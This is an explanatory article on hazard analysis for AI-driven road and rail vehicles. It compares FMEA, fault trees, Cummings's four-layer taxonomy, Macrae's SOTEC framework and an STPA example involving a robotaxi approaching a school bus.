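# Hazard analysis for AI in surface transport: examining oversight, design, maintenance and testing

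## What hazard analysis is and what AI changes

Hazard analysis identifies how a system could cause harm. Engineers do it while they can still change a design, and investigators do it after a crash to work out what went wrong. In surface transport, the system is a vehicle that runs on roads or rails (a car, van, bus, truck, tram or train), together with the people and companies that build and operate it. Many of these vehicles now rely on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that learns from examples, to detect what is around them and to steer and brake. Engineers developed hazard analysis methods for parts such as valves, relays and brakes, and these methods are harder to apply to AI software.

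### Losses, hazards and risk

A loss is an outcome the analysis aims to prevent, such as death, injury or damage. A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough surroundings, leads to a loss. For example, if a car with worn brake pads is following another car on a wet road and can no longer stop within the gap ahead, that inability is the hazard. Nothing bad happens while the traffic flows, but if the car in front brakes hard, the two collide and a passenger breaks a wrist, which is the loss. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, separate the two ideas because nobody in the following car controls the rain or the other driver, but its maker, owner and driver have some control over its brakes and its distance.

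The brake pads may have been thin for months because a garage skipped an inspection. Thin pads are a latent condition, a weakness that exists before an accident and does no harm until other events expose it.

Industries use the word "hazard" differently. The US Federal Transit Administration (2022), which supports and oversees public transport, calls a worn brake assembly a hazard and a resulting collision its consequence. Leveson and Thomas would call the worn brake a cause of the hazard. They worry that an analyst who starts with the brakes may never ask what else could leave a car unable to stop in time, such as a distracted driver or software that overestimates the gap ahead.

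The usual formula for risk is R = P × S, where P is the probability that the hazard arises and S is the severity of the outcome (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024, *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a white paper from the US Department of Transportation and NASA). Carmakers use a finer version that weighs severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (whether the people involved could still avoid the harm). Controllability is hard to assess when no human is driving, a problem Koopman and Widen (2024) raise in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*.

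### Three classic tools

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a part that fails. The analyst lists the components, asks how each could fail, traces the effects on the rest of the system and rates their severity. In a rail example from the Federal Transit Administration, a headlight switch fails and the train strikes an unseen object on the track. The agency issued hazard analysis guidelines in 2000 after the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, asked it to require an FMEA for every federally funded project that carries passengers. The method is good at exposing single points of failure, but it considers failures one at a time, so it can miss an accident that needs two things to go wrong together.

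Fault tree analysis starts from the accident and works back. The analyst names one undesired event, asks what could directly bring it about, and repeats the question for each answer until the causes are basic enough to stop. Logical "gates" join the events: an AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one. For the car on the wet road, a collision requires that the car ahead brakes hard (A) and that either the pads are worn (B) or the driver has looked away (C). If the three are independent,

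P(collision) = P(A) × [P(B) + P(C) − P(B) × P(C)].

With invented probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 for a given trip, the probability of a collision is 0.00069, or about 7 collisions in 10,000 trips. Perfect brakes would lower it only to 0.0005, while a driver who never looked away would lower it to 0.0002, so analysts can also use the tree to see where effort would reduce risk most.

The calculation is only as reliable as the fault tree behind it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) stresses that a tree contains only the faults its analyst thought realistic, and that each event in it either happens or does not. Half-worn brakes therefore do not fit naturally into a tree. NASA stopped using such calculations early in the Apollo programme, after one put the chance of a successful Moon mission unacceptably low. It relied on FMEA and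 other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

The Swiss cheese model describes how accidents happen but does not prescribe a procedure. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares a system's defences (alarms, barriers, trained staff, written procedures) to slices of cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Active failures, which are slips and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, tend to create short-lived holes. Latent conditions create longer-lasting ones. They result from decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers, and can lie dormant for years. Reason argues that the exact slip an operator will make is hard to foresee, but that people can find and repair latent conditions before an accident.

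Leveson and Thomas object that the Swiss cheese model, like the domino model, still depicts an accident as a chain of failures. Their alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for hazards in the commands and feedback between the parts of a system. The choice of model matters in practice because, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out, a model's assumptions shape the analysis and its results. Investigators whose method looks for broken parts, for example, will tend to find them. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) writes that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and considers their assumptions about causes incomplete. Leveson has a stake in this argument, having developed the main alternative to those tools, but vehicles that learn from data lend it some support.

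### AI in road and rail vehicles

AI does many jobs in surface transport, and mistakes matter far more in some than in others. Yu and colleagues sort these jobs by role. Recommending music on the dashboard is a supporting role. Predicting traffic to choose a route is a functional role, in which an error makes the trip worse but seldom dangerous. Detecting obstacles, recognising lanes and forecasting when a safety-related part will need maintenance are safety-critical. AI can also work outside the vehicle, in traffic management and signalling.

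Driverless taxis attract the most attention, but trucks use the same technology. In April 2022, a tractor-trailer from the company TuSimple hit a concrete barrier. In the IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, M. L. Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at the US road safety regulator, blames faulty software for this crash and several others. On the railways, automated train control does some of the human operator's work, while automated people movers, such as airport shuttles, run without an operator. Running a shuttle on a protected guideway is much easier than driving a car on a city street, and the shuttle may not need any learned software.

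In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The proposal for one of them, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), covers cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, but not trains.

An AI-driven road vehicle turns sensor data into movement in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply the readings. Perception software converts these into a list of objects with positions and labels, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead. Localisation software places the vehicle on a map. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next. Planning software picks a path and a speed, and control software turns the plan into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. Some newer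 systems merge several of these stages into one learned network.

An error at one stage can pass through the later ones. In June 2022 a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) from the company Cruise began a left turn across traffic on a feasible path. Halfway through, its software predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would also turn, which was physically impossible at the Prius's speed. Because of this faulty prediction, the software commanded the robotaxi to brake. The brakes worked correctly and stopped it in the middle of the intersection, where the Prius ran into it, injuring passengers in both cars.

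Engineers write some of this software by hand and train the rest. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) describes supervised learning, in which developers collect examples labelled with the right answers, such as images marked as containing a pedestrian or not. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs closely match those answers. Developers hope the model will also give right answers for images outside the collection. They use the technique to detect pedestrians, traffic signs and road markings.

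### Driver assistance and automated driving

Driver assistance steers, brakes or accelerates, but a human driver must supervise throughout. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere a human could drive). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5 and classes Levels 1 and 2 as driver support. Collision warnings and momentary interventions, such as emergency braking, do not count towards a level. SAE's vocabulary excludes "self-driving", but the British standards body BSI (2023) keeps it as the term the public understands best.

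The distinction determines whom and what an analyst must examine. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot driver assistance failed to brake for a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts the NTSB's findings that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing its path and that the design allowed the driver to disengage from driving for long stretches. Explaining the crash requires both findings. Yu and colleagues add that shared control combines the hazards of human driving and automation and creates new ones where the two interact. They do not conclude that shared control is riskier overall, since a human and a machine can also catch each other's mistakes.

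Each system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its developers designed it. A domain might be motorways in dry weather, or a few districts of a single city. Safety engineers have traditionally relied on a human to respect such limits, as when a pilot declines to fly into a storm. Koopman and Widen argue that a vehicle without a driver must enforce its own limits. It should not start a trip that would leave the domain, and it needs a safe response when sudden fog or a closed road puts it outside the domain.

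Stopping is sometimes a poor response, even when it is the obvious one. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents injured someone, but blocking a fire engine raises the risk for people who may be streets away from the robotaxi.

### What learned components change

Brakes, wiring and sensors in an AI-driven vehicle still fail in the same ways as before, and FMEA and fault trees still apply to them. These methods are harder to apply to the learned software.

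An engineer can specify that a given pressure on a brake pedal must produce a given force at the wheel. Nobody can write an equally complete rule for recognising a pedestrian, who may be pushing a bicycle, sitting in a wheelchair or carrying a sofa, so the training examples stand in for the specification. Wäschle and colleagues note that such a collection is incomplete by definition, and that a neural network, the usual form of learned model, does not break down into the hierarchy of sub-functions that ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, calls for. An FMEA therefore lacks a full statement of what the component should do, and a fault tree lacks dependable probabilities. Developers can measure how often a model errs on test data, but the result reveals little about how it handles inputs that nobody considered in training, and Yu and colleagues warn that many hazards arise from such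 inputs.

Accidents can also happen when every part is working. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars in Washington State with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ship's motion triggered the device, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks had cleared the decks. A similar but more dangerous problem occurred in March 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. The lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the software rejected that reading and used its own estimate, which assumed a bus of normal dimensions.

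ISO 26262 fits such cases badly because it ties hazards to malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, adds the idea of a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the requirements or a technical limit that produces hazardous behaviour under a particular triggering condition, here the presence of an articulated bus. Koopman and Widen consider this an advance but point out that the standard still relies on the assumption that developers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment. Reliability does not solve this problem, because software can consistently put the rear of every articulated bus in the wrong place and create a danger each time.

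Learned behaviour also shifts, even if nobody changes the software. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Cummings describes "model drift", in which the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct outputs changes over time. For example, a fleet may move to a city with a different kind of bus, or new types of scooter may appear on the streets. Developers respond by retraining the model and releasing an update, which may fix the known problem but also change behaviour in other situations. Analysts therefore need to check that findings about one version still hold before applying them to the next.

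When driving is automated, people can still make errors in writing the code, labelling the training images, assessing the risks and deciding when to update. Advocates of automation often cite the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's figure that drivers cause 94 per cent of crashes, and infer that removing the driver removes most of the danger. Cummings replies that the agency itself described the driver's error as the last event in a causal chain and warned against treating it as the cause. Automated vehicles could still have fewer accidents despite their programmers' mistakes, because they have no drunk or tired drivers. But more of the errors are latent conditions in Reason's sense, and one mistake can affect every vehicle that runs the same software. Cummings's taxonomy gives investigators four layers in which to look for these errors: oversight, design, maintenance and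 testing.

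## The four layers and what to look for in each

Cummings was a US Navy pilot for nine years, starting in the 1980s, when computers were replacing analogue controls in aircraft. She saw accidents involving misunderstandings between pilot and machine, according to *Physics Today*'s *Q&A* (2026). Now a professor at George Mason University, she set out her taxonomy in "A Taxonomy for AI Hazard Analysis", published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2024. In a second paper, *Identifying AI Hazards and Responsibility Gaps*, published in *IEEE Access*, Cummings (2025) paired hazards with cases in which nobody is clearly responsible for a harm.

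Cummings explained the need for such a scheme in an earlier paper, *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023). She observed that researchers had written a great deal about machine learning but rather little about how using it in a vehicle or weapon should change the way engineers specify, design and test the whole system. Industry and government had not agreed on how to test such systems either. Several teams may have made the decisions behind a late braking command, some of them months earlier, so an investigator needs a list of places to look.

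### From slices of cheese to four layers

Cummings's talk on self-driving hazards, *Are We There Yet?*, presented vehicle safety as an "Embedded AI Swiss Cheese Model". Its four layers (oversight, design, maintenance and testing) are broader than the alarms and procedures that form the slices in Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each layer is an area of work that can stop a hazard or let it through, and design can also create one. A hole in a layer is a latent condition, such as a missing requirement or a test that nobody ran.

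*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, criticises the Swiss cheese model for treating failure as random, when risk depends on how an organisation and its technology fit together. This is a little unfair to Reason, who traced the longer-lasting holes to decisions by managers and designers. But the image of holes lining up by chance does suggest that the slices are independent, which they seldom are in a company.

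Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If each of the four layers misses one hazard in ten, and the misses are independent, the share that gets through all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one hazard in 10,000. If a single cause, such as a rushed launch date, makes all four layers miss the same hazards, the share is one in ten. An analyst who finds holes in several layers should therefore check whether one decision produced them all. *Unsafe at any AUC* goes further and recommends designs that remove the hazard altogether, as a protected guideway largely does for an airport shuttle, so that fewer defences are necessary.

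### What belongs in each layer

The descriptions below draw on Cummings's articles and talks from 2021 to 2026. The boundaries between the layers are provisional, and some findings will fit more than one layer.

Oversight means setting limits on the system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Regulators do this when they issue or suspend permits, company managers when they decide where vehicles may run, and safety drivers and remote staff when they watch vehicles in service. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, warned against accepting a demonstration, in which a system appears almost ready for service, as a substitute for testing. She wanted companies and agencies to agree on certification criteria before the technology reached the public. In a later talk, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, Cummings (2025) recommended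 that organisations appoint a chief officer for AI risk or safety. An analyst should check what powers such an officer has, because one who cannot halt a service adds no protection.

Design covers what engineers require of the system and how they build it. Cummings describes one hole in this layer most fully, the "latent functionality gap", which occurs when engineers believe a system is more capable than it is. She uses "brittleness" to mean learned software's difficulty with inputs unlike its training data. If the requirements ignore brittleness, a person may suddenly have to take over an unplanned task with too little time or information to do it. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, for instance, could not detect that its safety driver was distracted.

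Cummings's list of fourteen points for writing requirements includes finding out where the AI is brittle, what new tasks this creates for people, and how time pressure affects their decisions. The choice of model also belongs in this layer. She cites her earlier research with a colleague, which identified at least ten subjective decisions by developers that could affect a model's quality. There is no accepted practice for reviewing these decisions, so an analyst needs the developers' reasons as well as the finished model. Design also includes resistance to tampering. In one demonstration she cites, a small piece of tape on a speed limit sign made a Tesla go 85 mph instead of 35.

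Maintenance keeps the system fit for the conditions in which it runs. For an AI model, that includes checking for model drift. Cummings (2024), in *AI Deployment Lessons Learned*, says maintaining AI is as important as creating it. She has called for a specialist workforce to curate data, check the quality of models, judge whether old data still apply and work out with testers what a problem will affect. The workload could be large, because a study she cites found that an average of 3.4 per cent of the items in ten major datasets were wrongly labelled. At that rate, a million street images would include 34,000 mislabelled ones.

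Cummings also asks for two kinds of record that would help later investigations. One is an incident repository, where users and supervisors log strange or mistaken behaviour even if it did no harm. The other is a periodic audit of data and models for bias and drift. In 2023 she knew of no organised programme of such audits across companies or agencies, so an investigator may find no audit records.

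Companies test a system to find out whether it does what its designers intended, and whether their intentions were sound. Cummings says tests have to cover three sources of uncertainty: the environment, human behaviour and the AI's blind spots. Engineers have long dealt with bad weather and unpredictable people, but blind spots are newer. The usual sequence of development tests followed by operational tests handles them poorly, partly because the software keeps changing after the tests end.

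Companies prefer to do most of their testing in simulation, which costs less and is easier to schedule. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems*, concludes from the experience with cars that only real-world testing will reliably expose latent failure modes. It is hard to find a hazard in simulation if the simulator's builders never thought to include it. However, road testing also puts other road users at risk while the company learns.

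### Questions to ask and documents to request

The table lists questions an analyst can ask about each of the four layers. It is a working list based on the descriptions above and does not reproduce the subcategories of Cummings's taxonomy.

| Layer | Question | Documents that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Who can stop the service, and has anyone ever done so? | Safety management system, job descriptions, records of suspensions |
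| Oversight | What must the operator report, and did it? | Permit conditions, crash and near-miss reports, letters to and from the regulator |
| Oversight | Can supervisors notice a problem and act in time? | Staff rosters, training records, logs of alerts and responses |
| Design | Which situations did the designers assume the system could handle? | Requirements, definition of the operational design domain, hazard log |
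| Design | How does the vehicle respond when its software is uncertain? | Safety case, fallback specification, recorded software outputs |
| Design | What does the design ask people to do, and how quickly? | Interface specification, results of user trials |
| Maintenance | Do the training data and maps still match the streets or tracks in use? | Version histories of data and maps, audit reports |
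| Maintenance | When did the company learn of each fault, and when did each vehicle get the fix? | Issue tracker, release notes, installation logs |
| Maintenance | Were the sensors clean and correctly aligned? | Workshop and calibration records |
| Testing | Which software version did the company test, and under what conditions? | Test plans, results sorted by version |
| Testing | How closely do simulated results match those from the road or track? | Simulator validation reports, vehicle logs |
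| Testing | Did testers repeat earlier tests after an update? | Results of regression tests, which check that old functions still work |

A safety management system sets out how a company finds and controls risks in its daily operations, and who is responsible for doing so. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An article in Scientific American proposes that regulators require both for automated driving. The safety case would list the reasonably foreseeable hazards and show how the developer had reduced each one, with measurements from supervised driving in real conditions. Developers would also have to report near misses, violent manoeuvres and every time a human took control.

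Reports of that kind are useful because they show hazards that have not yet caused a loss. Suppose a bus fleet's logs contain thirty hard stops beside the same parking bay and no collisions. An analyst who asks only for crash reports will miss the problem, whereas the logs would prompt a design question (how does the software classify what is in the bay?) and a maintenance question (does the map show the bay?).

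How many of these questions an analyst can answer depends on their access. A company's own safety team can open the issue tracker, and an official investigator may be able to demand it, but a journalist or researcher will usually have to work from public reports and permits. If a document is missing, the analyst should record that it is missing without assuming the worst. The team may have done the work without writing it down, although the company cannot show that it did.

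### Filing a finding that fits two layers

In an invented case, a city's trams use machine-learning software to detect obstacles. On 3 March, engineers discover that the software loses track of cyclists when the sun is low. They finish a fix on 17 March, but the trams do not receive it until 28 April. On 14 April, a tram hits a cyclist at sunset.

The analyst should first separate the software fault from the delay in installing the fix. The software's trouble with low sun is a design finding, and asking why nobody caught it before launch may lead to a testing finding. The fix had been ready for four weeks when the accident happened. That delay fits under maintenance, because the company was slow to update its vehicles, and under oversight, because managers knew about the fault and kept the trams running at full speed at sunset.

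One workable rule is to choose the main layer by who was holding the fix while it waited. The main layer is maintenance if the fix was with the team that installs updates, testing if it was in a queue for the test track, and oversight if it needed a signature from a safety committee that meets every two months. The analyst files the finding once under its main layer, tags the other layer, and records the evidence and the reason for the choice so that a colleague who disagrees can see what the disagreement is about.

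Filing the delay only under maintenance suggests one remedy, faster installation. The oversight tag adds a second, slowing the trams or putting a second person in the cab at sunset, which would have worked on 3 March, before any fix existed. Filing the delay as two findings would also preserve both remedies, but it would distort any later count of findings by layer.

Other classification schemes also allow overlap. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) lets its hazard categories overlap because AI risks are interconnected. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) gives each hazard a code that lists every stage of the AI life cycle it belongs to. The code for an inadequate description of the operational design domain, for example, has four stage numbers.

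Six weeks between writing a fix and installing it may be reasonable. Some of that time should go on testing, because a small change can cause trouble elsewhere, and a company that installed every fix overnight could miss those problems. The analyst should compare the delay with the time that proper tests needed. If the tests took five days and the fix then waited for a routine monthly release, the rest of the delay is hard to defend.

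### Macrae's SOTEC framework

Carl Macrae of Nottingham University Business School approached the same problem through the study of organisations. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), he reanalysed the 2018 Uber crash using 48 public sources, including NTSB investigation documents, company reviews and press reports. He labelled every relevant factor in each source, then compared and merged the labels into a small set of concepts that covered them all. This produced 24 patterns of failure in five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning knowledge) and cultural. The framework is called SOTEC, after the domains' initials.

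The table gives one pattern from each domain. The last column is an approximate match with the four layers and does not come from Macrae.

| Domain | Where the risk arises | Example of a pattern | Nearest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Dependence between parts of the system | Failure cascade: an error spreads through linked functions with little chance to intervene | Design |
| Organisational | Roles, supervision and rules | Regulatory void: no authority sets or checks safety standards | Oversight |
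| Technological | Abilities and limits built into the machine | Sensitivity smoothing: the software plays down warnings to give a smoother ride | Design |
| Epistemic | What people know about how the system can fail | Learning lag: vehicles produce surprises faster than staff can study them | Testing or maintenance |
| Cultural | Shared values, habits and beliefs | Concern quashing: staff fear the consequences of raising a safety problem | Oversight, loosely |

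Macrae treats the domains as overlapping and is particularly interested in how the patterns reinforce each other. Press reports, for example, linked Uber's decision to put one operator in each test car instead of two to a push for more autonomous miles. An analyst using the four layers would record the missing operator under oversight. SOTEC connects that finding to a cultural pattern Macrae calls "performative production", in which a company pursues a public number that is a poor measure of safety. If the pressure for miles remains, restoring the second operator may only move the problem to another part of the programme.

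Macrae also suggests that the framework applies beyond the Uber case. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the side of a tractor-trailer, in a crash almost identical to the one that killed Joshua Brown three years earlier. He thinks "insensitivity to experience", an epistemic pattern in which an organisation fails to learn from past events, may help explain the repetition. This is plausible, but he offers it as a brief illustration and did not study what Tesla knew or did between the two crashes.

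### Choosing between the two schemes

SOTEC is better than the four layers at explaining why an organisation left a hole in its defences. It has a named pattern for each of commercial pressure, fear of speaking up and misplaced faith in human vigilance, whereas the four layers have no separate category for culture. An analyst can put these issues under oversight, but the layer's name doesn't prompt anyone to look for them.

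The four layers cover maintenance better than Macrae's 24 patterns, none of which deals directly with ageing maps, mislabelled data, misaligned sensors or a model that has drifted. This is probably because he started from the case of a test vehicle still in development, whose worst problems had little to do with age. A fleet that has carried passengers for five years has had more time to go out of date. The layers also correspond roughly to teams and their records, so it is clear who can act on a finding. By contrast, no single team can fix "existential pressure", Macrae's term for the fear that a company will fail unless it reaches the market quickly.

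Cummings worries that companies rely too heavily on simulation, while one of Macrae's patterns, "simulatory inattention", describes a company that used it too little before putting cars on public roads. These complaints are compatible, because a developer can use simulation to find obvious faults before anyone is at risk and still need road tests to find the ones it did not foresee. An analyst should therefore ask what each kind of test was for, since the number of simulated or real miles does not by itself show whether the testing was adequate.

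SOTEC requires more evidence. Nearly half of Macrae's sources were press reports, many based on accounts from people inside the company, so he words his claims about Uber's culture cautiously. Few accidents attract so much reporting. Without interviews or internal messages, an analyst looking for a bad safety culture after a death is likely to find one, because almost any decision can look reckless once the outcome is known. Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on a single case. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) later applied it to healthcare and added patterns of resilience, which can counter the risks. An investigator can apply that idea by looking for what went right, such as a remote assistant stopping the rest of the fleet.

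For most work, the four layers are the better starting point. A small operator checking a new shuttle service can go through the questions in a few days with documents it already has. SOTEC is worth adding when holes appear in several layers at once, when a company repeats an accident, or when an inquiry has the power to interview staff. Chris Ansell, who directs the Center for Catastrophic Risk Management, advises a similar order in *The AI Two-Step*, looking first at the failures of the technology and then at how it interacts with the organisation around it. In the tram case, an analyst using the four layers would establish who held the fix and for how long. Adding SOTEC would prompt the analyst to ask whether any of the engineers had wanted to slow the trams in March, and what happened when they said so.

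## Describing the system and finding its hazards in advance

An analyst who starts after an accident, as in the tram case, already knows one way the system can cause harm. Before any accident, the analyst has to use a description of the system to work out how it could cause harm. Suppose a company is about to launch robotaxis in a US city and wants to know what could go wrong when one approaches a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing. State laws generally require traffic to stop, because children may be crossing the road. The example is invented, but real robotaxis have driven past school buses in this situation.

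### Choosing a method

A fault tree looks like a natural way to begin. Suppose the robotaxi has two separate detectors for flashing lights, and each misses them once in 1,000 hours. The car drives on only if both miss, so the analyst joins the two misses with an AND gate and multiplies:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one joint miss in a million hours. As with the four layers, the multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent. If the developers trained both detectors on the same images, and few of those images showed buses at dusk, both will tend to miss at dusk. Suppose 5 per cent of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects both, and the rest are independent. The joint rate is then

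0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

or about 51 per million hours, roughly 51 times the first estimate. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Halving the independent misses would lower the figure only to about 50, while cutting the shared portion from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would lower it to about 11.

An analyst can add a shared cause to a fault tree as a separate branch, but must first suspect it and then estimate its probability. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem with a lithium-ion battery used in aircraft. The manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the aircraft's smoke-clearing system.

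Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, rejects both FMEA and fault trees for AI because they suit hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates that engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning each has a definite cause that only a change to the design or its documentation can remove. A developer can still count how many times a detector misses flashing lights per 1,000 hours, but the count depends on where the car drives. It will rise if the fleet moves to a district with more school buses, even though the software has not changed. Both methods still work as well as before for cameras, connectors and brake actuators.

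Listing malfunctions becomes unmanageable for a complete automated driving system. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) cites a project on an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder. Its engineers combined every malfunction with every driving situation, as ISO 26262 suggests, and produced more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios. Many were duplicates, because different faults can make a vehicle do the same thing. For example, a car may drift into the oncoming lane because of poor lane detection, a wrong position on the map, a bad steering signal or a damaged wheel.

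Graubohm and colleagues start with the errors an observer could see the vehicle make. They list six main deviations: accelerating, braking or turning when it should not, and failing to do each when it should. In a hypothetical case with 100 driving situations and 200 possible malfunctions, an analyst would have to review 20,000 combinations. Using the six deviations instead of the malfunctions would reduce that to 600. The analyst looks for causes only after establishing which deviations are dangerous.

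STPA follows the same order and extends it to people and organisations. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons it found every cause that the older methods found, as well as others, and took less time and money. They refer readers to presentations at MIT's STPA workshops for the evidence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging given the effort involved, but the judgement was made in hindsight and the pilot did not involve transport.

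For the robotaxi, a sensible division is to use STPA for the whole system, including the learned software and the staff, and FMEA for the hardware. STPA is designed to consider the worst case and leave out probability, so it will not show which of two hazards is more likely. A company choosing which to fix first will need other evidence.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and the boundary

The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system what they cannot accept losing. For the robotaxi, the list might be:

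- L-1: death or injury.
- L-2: damage to vehicles or other property.
- L-3: people, including emergency crews, fail to reach their destination.

The next step is to draw a boundary around the parts the company can at least partly control. Its cars, software, maps and staff are inside. The bus, its driver and the children are outside, so the company has to prevent harm without relying on any of them to behave well. The regulator is also outside, but the analysis should include it because its decisions constrain the company.

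Three hazards are enough for the example, each with the losses it could cause in brackets:

- H-1: The robotaxi moves through the area where children may be crossing to or from a stopped school bus [L-1].
- H-2: The robotaxi is too close to another road user for either of them to avoid a collision [L-1, L-2].
- H-3: The robotaxi is stationary where it blocks other traffic [L-1, L-3].

Leveson and Thomas offer several checks on a list of hazards. "The camera misses the lights" does not belong on the list because, like a worn brake, it is only a cause. Each hazard must also be a state that the company wants to prevent altogether. "The robotaxi is near a school bus" fails this check, since a taxi in a city cannot avoid buses. The word "unsafe" is best left out because the list is meant to define it. A list of more than about ten hazards usually means the analyst has gone into detail too early.

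Each hazard is restated as a safety constraint, a requirement that would prevent it. For H-1, the robotaxi must stay out of the crossing area while children may be using it. A second kind of constraint applies if the first fails. If the robotaxi enters the area, it must detect this and stop before it reaches anyone.

A list of hazards like this one includes little about the surroundings that could make them deadly. In *Systematizing the Unusual*, Czarnecki (2026) offers a method called GOBI for identifying such conditions before STPA. The analyst takes a structured vocabulary of things found on and around roads and combines each item with prompts such as "malfunctioning", "illegal" or "exploding". Czarnecki found recordings even for a combination as unlikely-sounding as "exploding manhole". The resulting catalogue has more than 300 hazardous conditions, illustrated by over 1,000 recordings,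 many from dashboard cameras.

People post videos of strange events far more often than of ordinary ones, so the catalogue is a poor guide to how common each condition is. The same bias helps in discovering what can happen at all. Applying the prompts to the school bus brings up a bus with one broken lamp, a bus whose driver has forgotten to switch the lights off, and a car overtaking illegally from behind the robotaxi.

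### Step 2: the control structure

A control structure is a diagram showing who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. In the example, the parts from top to bottom are the regulator, the company, remote assistance, the driving software and the vehicle. Remote assistance means staff away from the vehicle who advise or direct the driving software when it asks for help. The table gives the same structure in words.

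| Controller | What it directs | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Company | Grant, restrict or suspend the permit | Crash reports, complaints |
| Company | Remote assistance | Procedures, training, staffing levels | Call records, reports from assistants |
| Company | Driving software | Software releases, maps, permitted streets and hours | Vehicle logs |
| Remote assistance | Driving software | Wait, go round, pull over | Live video, requests for help |
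| Driving software | Vehicle | Brake, accelerate, steer | Camera images, lidar readings, speed |

Every controller acts on a process model, which is its picture of what it controls. For a person, this is a mental model. The driving software's process model might contain "bus ahead, stationary, lights flashing", and the regulator's might contain "this company has had no problems with school buses". Either can be wrong. A line on the diagram means only that a command or report can travel along it, not that it will arrive or that anybody will act on it.

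Drawing the structure can expose a problem before the formal search for hazards begins. In the table, the regulator receives crash reports and complaints. A robotaxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone produces no crash report, so the regulator will learn of it only if somebody complains. The company could find the incident in the vehicle logs, but only if someone searches them for school buses.

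The diagram should stay simple at first. Leveson and Thomas advise treating a group of people or devices as one controller and adding detail later. It doesn't matter at this stage whether remote assistance has three employees or three hundred, or which mobile network carries the video.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that creates a hazard by being given, withheld, mistimed, or held for the wrong length of time. The analyst checks each command in the structure for these four possibilities. The table does this for the driving software's command to brake.

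| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | UCA-1: The driving software does not command braking when the robotaxi is approaching a school bus that has stopped with its lights flashing | H-1 |
| Given | UCA-2: The driving software commands hard braking for a parked bus with its lights off while a motorcycle is following closely | H-2 |
| Mistimed | UCA-3: The driving software commands braking too late to stop 10 metres short of a school bus with its lights flashing | H-1 |
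| Held for the wrong length of time | UCA-4: The driving software releases the brakes while the bus is still stopped with its lights flashing | H-1 |

Each entry lists the controller, the command, how it goes wrong, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances are essential because they determine whether an action such as braking is safe. They must describe the real situation, not the software's estimate of it. An entry such as "Releases the brakes when it wrongly classifies the bus as parked" mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes and could lead the analyst to overlook the others.

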